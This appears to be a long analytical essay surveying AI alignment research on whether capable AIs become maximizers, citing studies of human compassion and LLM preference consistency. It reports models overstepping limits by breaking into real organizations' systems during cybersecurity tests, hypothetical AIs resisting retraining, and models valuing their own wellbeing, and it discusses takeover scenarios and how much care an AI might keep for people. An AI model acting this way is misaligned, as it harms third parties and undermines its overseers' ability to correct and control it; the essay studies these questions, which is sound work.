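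Ngo's *Aligning to Virtues* (2026) makes a related proposal to train AIs to have virtues such as integrity and kindness instead of fixed rules or goals about outcomes. An AI that cares about outcomes has an incentive to gain power and can easily talk itself into a white lie. A deep commitment to honesty makes such a lie harder to justify. Ngo's 2023 example, in which someone reasons her way out of honesty, shows that the commitment would have to be strong.

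Commenters on *Aligning to Virtues* objected that people agree about virtues only because the words are vague, and asked whom a kind AI would be kind to. One wrote that an AI that plays fair may lose to one that will do whatever it takes. He also argued that the head of an aviation authority should be judged by whether planes crash, so he would prefer a cold calculator in that job to an honest AI that ignored consequences. Another commenter answered that a superintelligent calculator that aimed only to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes.

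The virtue-based accounts show that a capable agent could reflect on its values without reducing them to one goal. They don't show that training will produce such an agent, and they help less if the agent's idea of a virtue is wrong. Suppose the assistant judges a plan's kindness by how content people will say they are. The letter that leaves patients too embarrassed to complain would then rate as very kind, and the limits in the decision rule wouldn't change that. Ngo also expects virtuous AIs to be good at preserving their values when people try to train them to cause harm. An assistant firmly committed to its mistaken idea of kindness might resist retraining meant to correct it.

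## How consistent the values of people and trained models are

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence reflecting on its values, but researchers can test two predictions from this debate on people and current AI models. If values are shards, how much an agent does for others should vary with features of the situation that don't affect how much good it can do. If capable agents tend to turn their values into goals, more capable agents should choose more consistently and act more like maximizers. Both predictions could be true, since values might depend on context in today's agents but less so in more capable ones.

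### How steady people's care is

Someone who wanted to save as many lives as possible would normally value saving two children above saving one. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reports, from four studies, that the value people put on lives is related to how they feel, and that compassion may start to decline with the second endangered life. In the third study, describing several lives as a single unit reversed the decline. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) reports a similar decline in the brain's response to deaths and dangers in foreign countries.

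A person can be somewhat insensitive to numbers and still maximize. If her utility is the logarithm of the number of lives saved, she gains as much from saving 100 lives instead of 10 as from saving 1,000 instead of 100. But if utility rises with the number of lives, two children can't be worth less than one, and the same children can't be worth more under a different description. A contextual influence therefore explains the studies better, unless donors thought their money would do less good when more children needed it.

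Other experiments vary how identifiable the person in need is. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) describes a laboratory study in which some participants lost money and others could compensate them. People were more willing to compensate losers who had already been picked by chance than losers who were about to be picked, although they learned nothing about the losers in either case. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports field experiments on donations to a particular victim and to "statistical" victims, whom donors know only as numbers. After being taught that people tend to give more to a particular victim, participants gave less to that victim and no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell.

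This looks like a small example of the danger Soares described, in which an agent becomes consistent by caring less. But the underlying effect may not exist. The *Sympathy and callousness* page in FORRT's catalog of replications lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which failed. Whether the victim was identifiable explained about 0.0% of the variation in the outcome, with an upper limit of 0.3%. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

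A possible explanation is that visibility changes feelings more reliably than it changes donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes a series of experiments in which seeing a picture of a child affected people's emotions but not how much they were willing to give. In a later experiment, a personal letter from a child's parents led to smaller donations than a description of a hospital's work. Asking people first what they would give to one child did change what they offered a group, as did asking about their emotions before asking for money.

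Mood may also affect giving. In two studies in *Happy to help—if it’s not too sad* (Sabato and Kogut, 2021), people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, while people in a good mood gave about equally to both. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (Dickert, Kleber and colleagues, 2016) proposes that a victim's identity and the number of victims affect giving through different mental processes, so evidence against one effect need not count against the other.

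The failed replications remove the best-known example of contextual care, or at least shrink the effect to almost nothing. But they don't suggest that people are maximizers. A person who gives the same amount whether the appeal concerns one victim or many is still ignoring the number of victims. The order of the questions and the description of the lives also still seem to influence people, though neither changes how many lives are at stake.

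Effective altruists are the obvious counterexample. *The elusive power of the individual victim* suggests that donors who want the greatest impact may respond better to statistics than to a single story, but it doesn't test this. Such donors show that a person can choose by an explicit quantity, but not that the quantity governs the rest of her life. Someone who pledges a tenth of her income and gives it wherever it will save the most lives is maximizing the lives saved with that tenth, but not the amount she gives. If a friend falls ill, she may still spend the weekend at the hospital without calculating anything.

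### Whether stronger models choose more consistently

The best-known evidence that language models are moving towards maximizing comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question many times, with the outcomes in both orders.

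They then fitted a utility function with some noise in it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model prefers x to y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles. The largest had cycles in under 1% of triples, compared with the quarter that coin flips would produce. These models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximizer would. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option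 that had the highest utility for them more than 60% of the time.

The utilities included some that no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The value that models put on different quantities of something often fitted a logarithmic curve. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small and colleagues mention a similar human tendency to respond more to the proportion of lives at stake than to the absolute number.

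Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, but they mostly asked models what they would prefer without giving them a task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated a smaller version of the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models. They sometimes asked the question on its own and sometimes had the model choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

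The broad order of the rankings was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Whatever the model was writing, it ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another varied even more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the script, and for none in the other three contexts.

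Trhlik and colleagues also compared the effects of changing the context with those of trivial changes, using questions such as which country has better vibes. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, rewording the question in 10%, and changing the randomness of the model's answers in 5%.

Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least. If capability made values more uniform, one would expect the opposite, though five models are too few to establish a trend. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the most capable models are much less prone to framing effects, such as calling an event 60% likely and then refusing a favorable bet on it. The two findings may be compatible, since a capable model could be better both at ignoring changes that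 don't matter and at noticing that a Reddit post and a school essay have different readers.

### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether each model has a single ranking but makes errors in applying it. They had seven models whose weights anyone can download compare jokes, people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of atoms.

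If a model's choices come from one ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

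A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, much as a board of three consistent members can have cyclic preferences. By the researchers' measure, DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of 4.9 equally weighted rankings in the car dilemma, human respondents had 2.6 and Gemma 4 31B had one. Different rankings can reflect different values, as in a model made of shards, but they can also reflect different guesses. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which are matters of fact, also took 4.9 rankings. Chawla and colleagues say only that models choose *as if* they had several rankings, and make no claim about what happens inside them.

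Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function fits six models' estimates of what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. The result therefore concerns the models' judgment of someone else's values more than any values of their own.

A model might choose more carefully if it had to act on its choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models start on whichever task they picked. In one experiment, each model was shown 900 pairs of questions and chose which question in each pair to answer. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67. However, some weaker models tended to pick an option based on whether it came first or second. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60. In a similar experiment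 with office work, excluding the most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is a fair definition of incoherence, but the cause matters when judging whether a model is closer to having one goal. A strong model may be more consistent than a weak one only because it doesn't habitually pick option A.

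One of the more consistent preferences is uncomfortably close to the assistant's mistake. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. The models also preferred questions where they could be especially helpful and questions from people in distress. Other features of the questions might explain some of this, since the models themselves labeled the questions and often disagreed. But a model could become more consistent and still avoid questions with unwelcome answers just as strongly.

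### Whether the preferred outcome motivates the model

A maximizer works towards the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models do this. They first measured how each model ranked outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or enacting different policies. These rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the measurement. The researchers then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation. If it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was sometimes near the top of the model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom.

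Other models judged the resulting pairs of texts without knowing which prize each was written for. Leaving out ties, the text written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%. The models that wrote the texts could have done better, because urging them to try hard produced texts that won 76.8% of the time. Texts written to fund a harmful cause did worse, winning only 40.5% of the time against texts with no cause attached.

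So the models had a consistent ranking and room to improve, but a higher-ranked prize didn't make them write better. They may not have believed in the sponsor, and a longer project might give different results. Still, the pattern fits shards better than a utility function that guides everything. Safety training teaches a model to react to cues like a harmful purpose, but training may not have connected its opinion about a policy with the quality of its translations.

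*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related gap in three games where a player's interests conflict with the group's. When asked directly, models without an assigned persona seemed more concerned for others and the environment than their play suggested, and they favored their own payoff more than a model fitted to their answers predicted. A survey of the assistant's values could therefore overstate how much its care value will influence it once it has a budget to meet.

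### Values in ordinary conversations

Laboratory choices leave out most of what an assistant does. Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied real use in *Values in the Wild* (2025). They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some interpretation or judgment. A Claude model labeled the values that Claude seemed to express, and no person read the conversations.

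The labels included 3,307 different values. A few appeared in many kinds of conversations, such as helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Most were rare and specific to particular situations. Claude was unusually likely to express "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial events, and "human agency" when discussing the ethics of technology. It also expressed the same value as the user about 20% of the time when it supported the user's values, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them.

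Shard theory would lead one to expect this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence against a single goal. An assistant that cared only about being helpful would also talk about boundaries to someone with a possessive boyfriend and about accuracy to someone studying a war. The labels describe what the answers express, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations can't fully reveal the values behind them. Using one Claude model to judge another may also have inflated the counts of values like helpfulness. Most of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind the models of late 2026.

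### Systematic and erratic failures

If stronger models were becoming maximizers of slightly wrong goals, their failures should become more systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same problem at least 30 times, in most of their tests, and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's answers, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The paper's measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose errors have no consistent direction.

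They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more erratic its failures were, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Larger Qwen3 models failed more systematically on easy questions and more erratically on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their aim at the lowest point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

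Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that "incoherence" has a narrow technical meaning in their paper and that the experiments don't justify conclusions about future alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't determine the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the incoherence measure combines failures that have different causes and remedies.

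Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model can be more incoherent than another even though its answers vary less. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 10, which makes its incoherence 20%. A better model with a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 3 has an incoherence of 60%. A critic asked Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, why he should feel safe with a model that had a tiny bias and a variance a thousand times larger. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

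Sohl-Dickstein's point holds if the bias is measured against what people want. But these tests had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues say the training objective probably matched them. They warn that where the objective is wrong, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as the other errors shrink. The assistant is in this position because its target is reported contentment.

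### Restraint that depended on a belief

The clearest recent example of restraint that depends on context comes from four accidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic published an assessment of them in September 2026. The models had been told they were in an exercise with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

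One model, which Anthropic used only internally, concluded that it was in a copy of the internet. When it realized that the systems were real, it stopped at once. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that a company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In reruns with added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. How these models treated other people's property depended on what they believed about their situation, much as the maze network's cheese-seeking depended on where the cheese was.

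The dependence was unreliable, however. When Anthropic reran the internal model from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so its restraint may have been luck. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they weren't. Clearer evidence made it more likely to admit that it might do real harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

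Anthropic said in July that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that belief. Such bias is a serious weakness in a shard agent, because an influence that favors finishing the task can also affect the belief that would activate restraint. The luxury shard works the same way when it produces a charitable reason to buy a golden laptop. An assistant under pressure to cut costs might conclude that its patients' complaints are routine, and its care for them would then not be activated.

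If Mythos 5 had only been maximizing its chance of completing the task, it would have had no reason to stop when the evidence became unmistakable. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

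### Consistent choices without a maximizer

A model can rank cities by population consistently without wanting cities to grow, because it only needs information about them. It might rank outcomes in the same way, using what it has read about which ones people consider better. Zhou and Ackerman's competition suggests that such a ranking could be free of cycles and still have no effect on the model's plans. To maximize, the model would also have to use the ranking to choose its plans outside the questionnaire.

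Inconsistent choices are just as hard to interpret, because an agent with a single goal that nobody has measured could also make them. Suppose a model's only goal is its reader's approval. It will favor different outcomes in a Reddit post and a school essay because the readers differ, so its choices about lives and money will look incoherent. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects.

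A better test would be whether a model looks for situations in which its values apply. An assistant that maximized reported contentment would look for people to make content, while one with only contextual care might not act on that care until it met someone. Wang and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave their 20 models "free time" with a web browser and a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly drew mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read news about astronomy. None of this resembles a search for people to help. But the sessions lasted at most ten turns, the tools offered few ways to help anyone, and the invitation to take time off may have suggested that helping was not wanted.

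Even good evidence that these models have contextual values would not settle whether future models will. In the discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one commenter says that current language models neither maximize nor treat reward as their goal, but he expects both to change by default as models become more intelligent and reflect more. The measurements so far neither confirm nor refute this forecast. Stronger models contradict themselves less on questions asked without context, but they still respond to context, and they may fail more erratically on hard problems.

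The arguments about reflection also concern circumstances that none of these experiments created. For example, an assistant that ran a health service for years could read through its old decisions and notice that it had valued the same patient's comfort differently in a letter and in a budget.

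## What a small care value would secure beside stronger values

An AI that made its values consistent might keep its care for people but rank it far below its other values. If it also controlled most of the world's resources, what people got would depend on how much it cared, what form its care took, and whether additional resources eventually added little to its other values.

### Dividing the resources

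Let R be the AI's total resources, h the amount people receive, and x the amount it spends on everything else, so h + x = R. Assume the AI picks the split with the highest total value. It is then a maximizer overall, even if its care for humans is easy to satisfy.

With *linear care*, a split of resources is worth a·h + x, where h is the amount that goes to people, x is the amount that goes to the AI's stronger values, and a is less than 1. Each unit moved to people adds a and subtracts 1, so people get nothing, even if a is 0.99. One commenter gave the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. He eats only peaches and doesn't devote 1% of his pantry to apples.

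With *logarithmic care*, the AI values a split at w·ln(h) + x. When people have h units, one more unit adds about w/h. The AI keeps giving them units until this falls to 1, the value of a unit spent elsewhere, so people end up with w units if w is less than R.

*Threshold care* is a form of satisficing. It adds a fixed gain G once people have m units, and further units add nothing. An AI with at least m units gives people exactly m if G is greater than m, and nothing if G is smaller.

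The AI's other values might also have diminishing returns. Suppose the AI values a split of its resources at w·ln(h) + ln(x), where h is the amount that goes to people, x is the amount that goes to its other values, and w is the weight it puts on care for people. Then people get a fixed share of the total, w/(1 + w), however rich the AI becomes.

| Value of a split | Units people get if R is 1 million | If R is 1 billion | If R is 1 million and each unit for people costs ten |
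|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.9h + x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic: 100·ln(h) + x | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Threshold: x, plus 100 once h reaches 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Fixed share: 0.0001·ln(h) + ln(x) | about 100 | about 100,000 | about 10 |

Threshold care can be secure while taking few resources. In the table, the AI gives up 50 units in a million, and it has no reason to take them back as it grows richer. But its other values can outweigh its care. If supporting people takes 101 units instead of 50, they go from having enough to having nothing. With logarithmic care, what they have shrinks gradually instead. But using ln(h) overstates people's prospects, because it falls without limit as h approaches zero, so the AI would never leave them with nothing. With w·ln(1 + h), they would get w − 1 units if w is above 1, and none otherwise.

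Carlsmith's discussion of value fragility suggests that people might also do well if an AI could get 99% of its possible value from very few resources and needed whole galaxies only for the last 1%. Suppose R is 100, the first unit gives the AI's other values 99 points, and the remaining 99 units together add only one more. Linear care worth 0.02 points a unit would then secure all 99 for people. But if even one other value kept gaining 0.05 points from every unit, people would get nothing. As Carlsmith notes, the hungriest part of an AI's values will eventually dominate its use of resources.

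An AI that is nearly satisfied also has less reason to risk a takeover. The proposal to satisfy AIs on purpose, from Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, relies on this. But Carlsmith thinks the last 1% of satisfaction could be reason enough if takeover were easy and almost certain to succeed.

A shard agent might not add up its values, and a weak care value is unlikely to win every choice in a long project. The commenter who wrote about peaches concluded from this that a model's answer when asked once what it would choose may overstate what its care would secure over many steps.

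### The price of keeping people alive

How strongly an AI must care about people to keep them alive depends on how much it would give up by doing so. A commenter on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. With that delay, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space.

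The commenter who brought up peaches objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a slight preference. Greenblatt answered that by slight care he means a willingness to spend a tiny share of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. In the table's terms, Greenblatt expects fixed-share care to be more natural in a trained AI, while the commenter expects something closer to linear care. Neither has evidence from a trained AI.

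A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave an example that works like threshold care. In it, an AI loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives people, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would forgo 8 million stars rather than kill 8 billion people, but it wouldn't give them more stars than they needed. The reader thought there was only about a 1% chance that training would produce such an AI.

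Greenblatt lists three ways in which tiny amounts of care could fail to keep people alive:

- The AI might be impatient. If it discounts the future by 10% a year, a month's delay costs it about 0.9% by its own reckoning, almost nine million times as much as a billionth.
- Several AIs might be racing to expand, so that any AI that stopped to protect people would lose a substantial part of its resources.
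- The AI might never get around to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job on tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their other work.

A shard-based AI seems especially prone to this last failure, because its care value might not be active while it designs the machines that heat the oceans. All three failures can happen even if the AI doesn't maximize its care. Threshold care does no better than other kinds if protecting humans would mean giving up more than G, or if the AI never thinks about it.

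Tiny amounts of care would also do little for people during the takeover. If sparing them lowered the AI's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, its expected loss would be a thousandth of everything it hoped to win, which is a million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt expects that only much stronger care would prevent many of the resulting deaths.

Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs that took over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85%. If they had one, he thinks there is about a 20% chance it would be too weak, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it exists and is strong enough. Counting every cause of death, he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of killing everyone. The reader who brought up the stars put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt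 describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so these numbers mainly show how much two people can disagree while accepting much the same argument.

### What a trillionth of kindness would contain

In an exchange with Soares, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended the idea that AIs might be slightly kind, meaning that they would care a little whether the weak beings that happen to exist get what they want. He thought that devoting even a trillionth of an AI's resources to this could be enough to spare people. He wasn't confident that AIs would be kind, and he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. But he saw no reason to be almost certain that AIs would devote less than a trillionth of their resources to kindness, when humans, the only intelligent species we know of, would collectively devote far more than a millionth of theirs to protecting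 weak beings.

Christiano also argued that messy values make a little kindness more likely, since an AI with many different preferences has more chances for one of them to be kind. If each preference independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, an AI with ten million preferences would have about a 99.995% chance of having at least one kind preference. But preferences produced by the same training are unlikely to be independent, so the true probability could be far lower.

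The same arithmetic applies to unkind preferences. A commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of a taste for watching its enemies suffer or for exercising arbitrary power. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was objecting only to the confident claim that it would be indifferent to them and use them for their atoms. A small care value also offers little protection if using the same beings serves a stronger value. As another commenter pointed out, people devote some resources to animal welfare but far more to producing meat, cheese and eggs.

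Soares doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings that understand friendship. If people met a young alien civilization, he expected them to teach it about friendship rather than grant its wishes. An AI might likewise do nothing to give people what they want, because it could use the same resources for something similar that it liked better.

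This objection depends on the AI looking for the best use of the resources it sets aside for people. With threshold care, it could stop once people were living as they chose, even if it could imagine ways to improve them. But if leaving them alone and changing them both met the threshold, its other values would decide between the two, and they might favor the change.

Christiano replied that ordinary people try something else when the person they're trying to help hates the help. He thought only an unusual kind of utilitarian would keep giving help that its recipients considered as bad as murder. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their independence, and he didn't think avoiding killing people required a perfect theory of what they would want after long reflection.

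Soares worried that people might welcome an AI's help, approve of each small change, and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. An AI that only satisfices its care could still cause this by granting modest wishes. Another commenter asked why someone worried about ruining the aliens wouldn't leave them alone. Leaving people alone would be a good safeguard, though they would also need enough room and resources to look after themselves.

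By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them rather than kill them. He thought the argument supported at least a one-in-1,000 chance of this. He remained much more skeptical that an AI would treat people well in the intuitive way Christiano described.

The assistant would notice that its help was unwelcome, since its care value responds to complaints, but its only reaction might be to discourage people from complaining. Another participant in the wider debate argued that human care improved over thousands of years because those who received bad care pushed back and could often force a change. People under an all-powerful AI could object but couldn't force it to change.

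### Whether kindness survives reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought it possible but unlikely that an AI of roughly human ability would care about existing beings in a recognizable way. Even if it did, he expected its concept of kindness to diverge from ours as it reflected and became far more powerful. It might see no reason to favor the beings alive in 2022 over all the beings that could exist. It might also replace people with some idealized creature that it considered a better object of kindness.

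Christiano took this to mean that people, too, would want to replace existing beings if they thought for long enough, and he didn't believe it. Greenblatt also found it implausible that most people would, after reflection, favor ending human lives against the wishes of those living them. Habryka said they had missed his point, which wasn't mainly about impartiality. He compared an AI's future view of "existing weak agents" to a modern person's view of the gods and spirits people once believed in. The concept no longer picks out anything the modern person cares about in the old way, though she hasn't decided to be cruel to them.

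An AI would replace people with something better only if it maximized its revised kindness, or at least acted on every improvement it found. Satisficed care for the people who already exist would give it no reason to replace them. The comparison with gods is a problem even for satisficed care, because a threshold for people's welfare can't protect anyone once the AI no longer regards "people" or "welfare" as meaningful concepts.

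Others answered that the AI's kindness would influence its reflection. One commenter, using shard theory's terms, said that a shard for respecting weak beings might also guide how the AI revised its values and concepts. Another argued that agents won't put themselves through a process whose result would predictably horrify them, so an AI that felt anything like kindness before reflecting would try to keep something recognizably kind.

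Habryka replied that he expected the process to horrify him rather than the AI, because the AI would start with different assumptions about ethics and about how to reflect. He gave the example of people who reason their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. Their reasoning seems fine to them but appalls him.

This is a good reply to the claim that kind agents reflect safely, but it doesn't show that the result would be fatal. A third commenter pointed out that some options are acceptable under almost any version of kindness. Someone trying to help fish may not know whether to aim for pleasure, a natural habitat or freedom from interference, but all three rule out killing the fish. An AI that was unsure what kindness required could choose something that did reasonably well on every version. It would lose this protection if it settled on one version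 and searched for the option that served it best.

### Care that other values distort

The equations above determine what share of its resources an AI devotes to people, but not what people get from it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this distinction in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If an AI had all of humanity's values but gave them a low weight, people might get a small but wonderful corner of the universe. An AI with only some of those values might devote just as much to people and give them something dreadful.

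They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a tiny preference for "free people getting what they want", and imagine how the AI might act on it. It could grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It could separate people so that they couldn't kill each other, then let all but the most careful ruin their minds or lives with badly chosen wishes. It could satisfy people's spite and cruelty along with their love. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let their values change but nudge them towards what the AI prefers. It could decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it could copy human minds into a small computer and leave them alone, in which case the first to master the system might rule the others forever.

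Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many ways care can go wrong, not as predictions, and the examples don't show how likely training is to produce each one. Most of them would be just as bad if the AI satisficed its care. For example, a fixed budget for wishes limits the AI's care, but people could still destroy themselves within it.

They also argue that an AI's other preferences would distort its care. People want to preserve nature, but with enough power they would probably change it. They might, for instance, give anesthetics to animals that insect larvae are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change it.

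*Pessimistic Shard Theory* applies this worry to shards. It assumes for the sake of argument that an AI made of shards would end up with some care for people without much effort from its developers. The essay considers this alarming, because most of the things an AI could do to the people it keeps alive are bad for them. Its main example is adults who care enough about their dying parents to refuse to end their lives, but not enough to put them ahead of work or leisure. They send their parents to hospices that the essay regards as torturous.

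A reply defending the essay describes a hypothetical AI with three shards. One tries to keep people from dying, one makes diamonds and one gains power. The AI notices that if it removes everyone's arms and legs, people will get into fewer fights and be unable to jump off bridges, and it will have more resources for diamonds. All three shards favor the plan, and none of them responds to whether people are happy.

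This AI satisfices its care for people, so it needs only to keep them alive. Its other values then decide everything else about their lives. This makes satisficed care especially open to distortion, just as a satisficing assistant would frighten the hospital's patients if it chose the cheapest plan that passed. An assistant that always aimed for higher reports might at least spend more on people, though not necessarily in ways that helped them.

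The essay's argument is weakest where it moves from "most possible treatment is bad" to "people will probably suffer." An AI doesn't choose its treatment of people at random, and a value that keeps them alive will probably come from training that also rewarded other kinds of help. In the comments, one reader thought the hospice example showed cowardice rather than defective values. Another pointed out that a future with some terrible mistakes could still contain more good than bad. A third said that if an AI's refusal to allow euthanasia were the main problem left, people would already have escaped the real danger.

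The essay's defender maintained that there would be more suffering than happiness, and guessed that a randomly chosen human given godlike power would bring about such a future 40% of the time. The guess fell to 5% if the person first thought their values through under ideal conditions. Both are personal estimates, but they are a useful reminder that the people whose kindness Christiano takes as evidence have never held that much power.

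### Whether competition would erode small values

Even if early AIs cared a little about humans, their successors might not. In a later discussion of the same dispute, Eli Tyre argued that AIs will build other AIs, and that those better at seizing resources will leave more successors. Caring about people for their own sake seems unlikely to help an AI compete, so a small amount of care could disappear over many generations. For it to survive, early AIs would need to have it and agree to stop competing before selection removed it.

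How fast this happens depends on the share of its resources an AI uses to care for people. Suppose an AI that uses a billionth of its resources this way grows that much less each generation than a rival that uses none. After a million generations, it would be only about 0.1% smaller than the rival. If it used 1%, it would be about 37% of the rival's size after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 1,000. Selection would barely act against care that takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, but it wouldn't preserve that care either, so small copying errors could still erode it.

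Greenblatt replied to Tyre that AIs needn't lose their care to compete. An AI that cares about people could still do what was necessary to keep power in the long run, then use a small share of its resources to help them once it was secure. Tyre partly agreed, because he thought patience and planning could substitute for competitive values. Less care would then be lost if AIs became patient strategists within a few generations.

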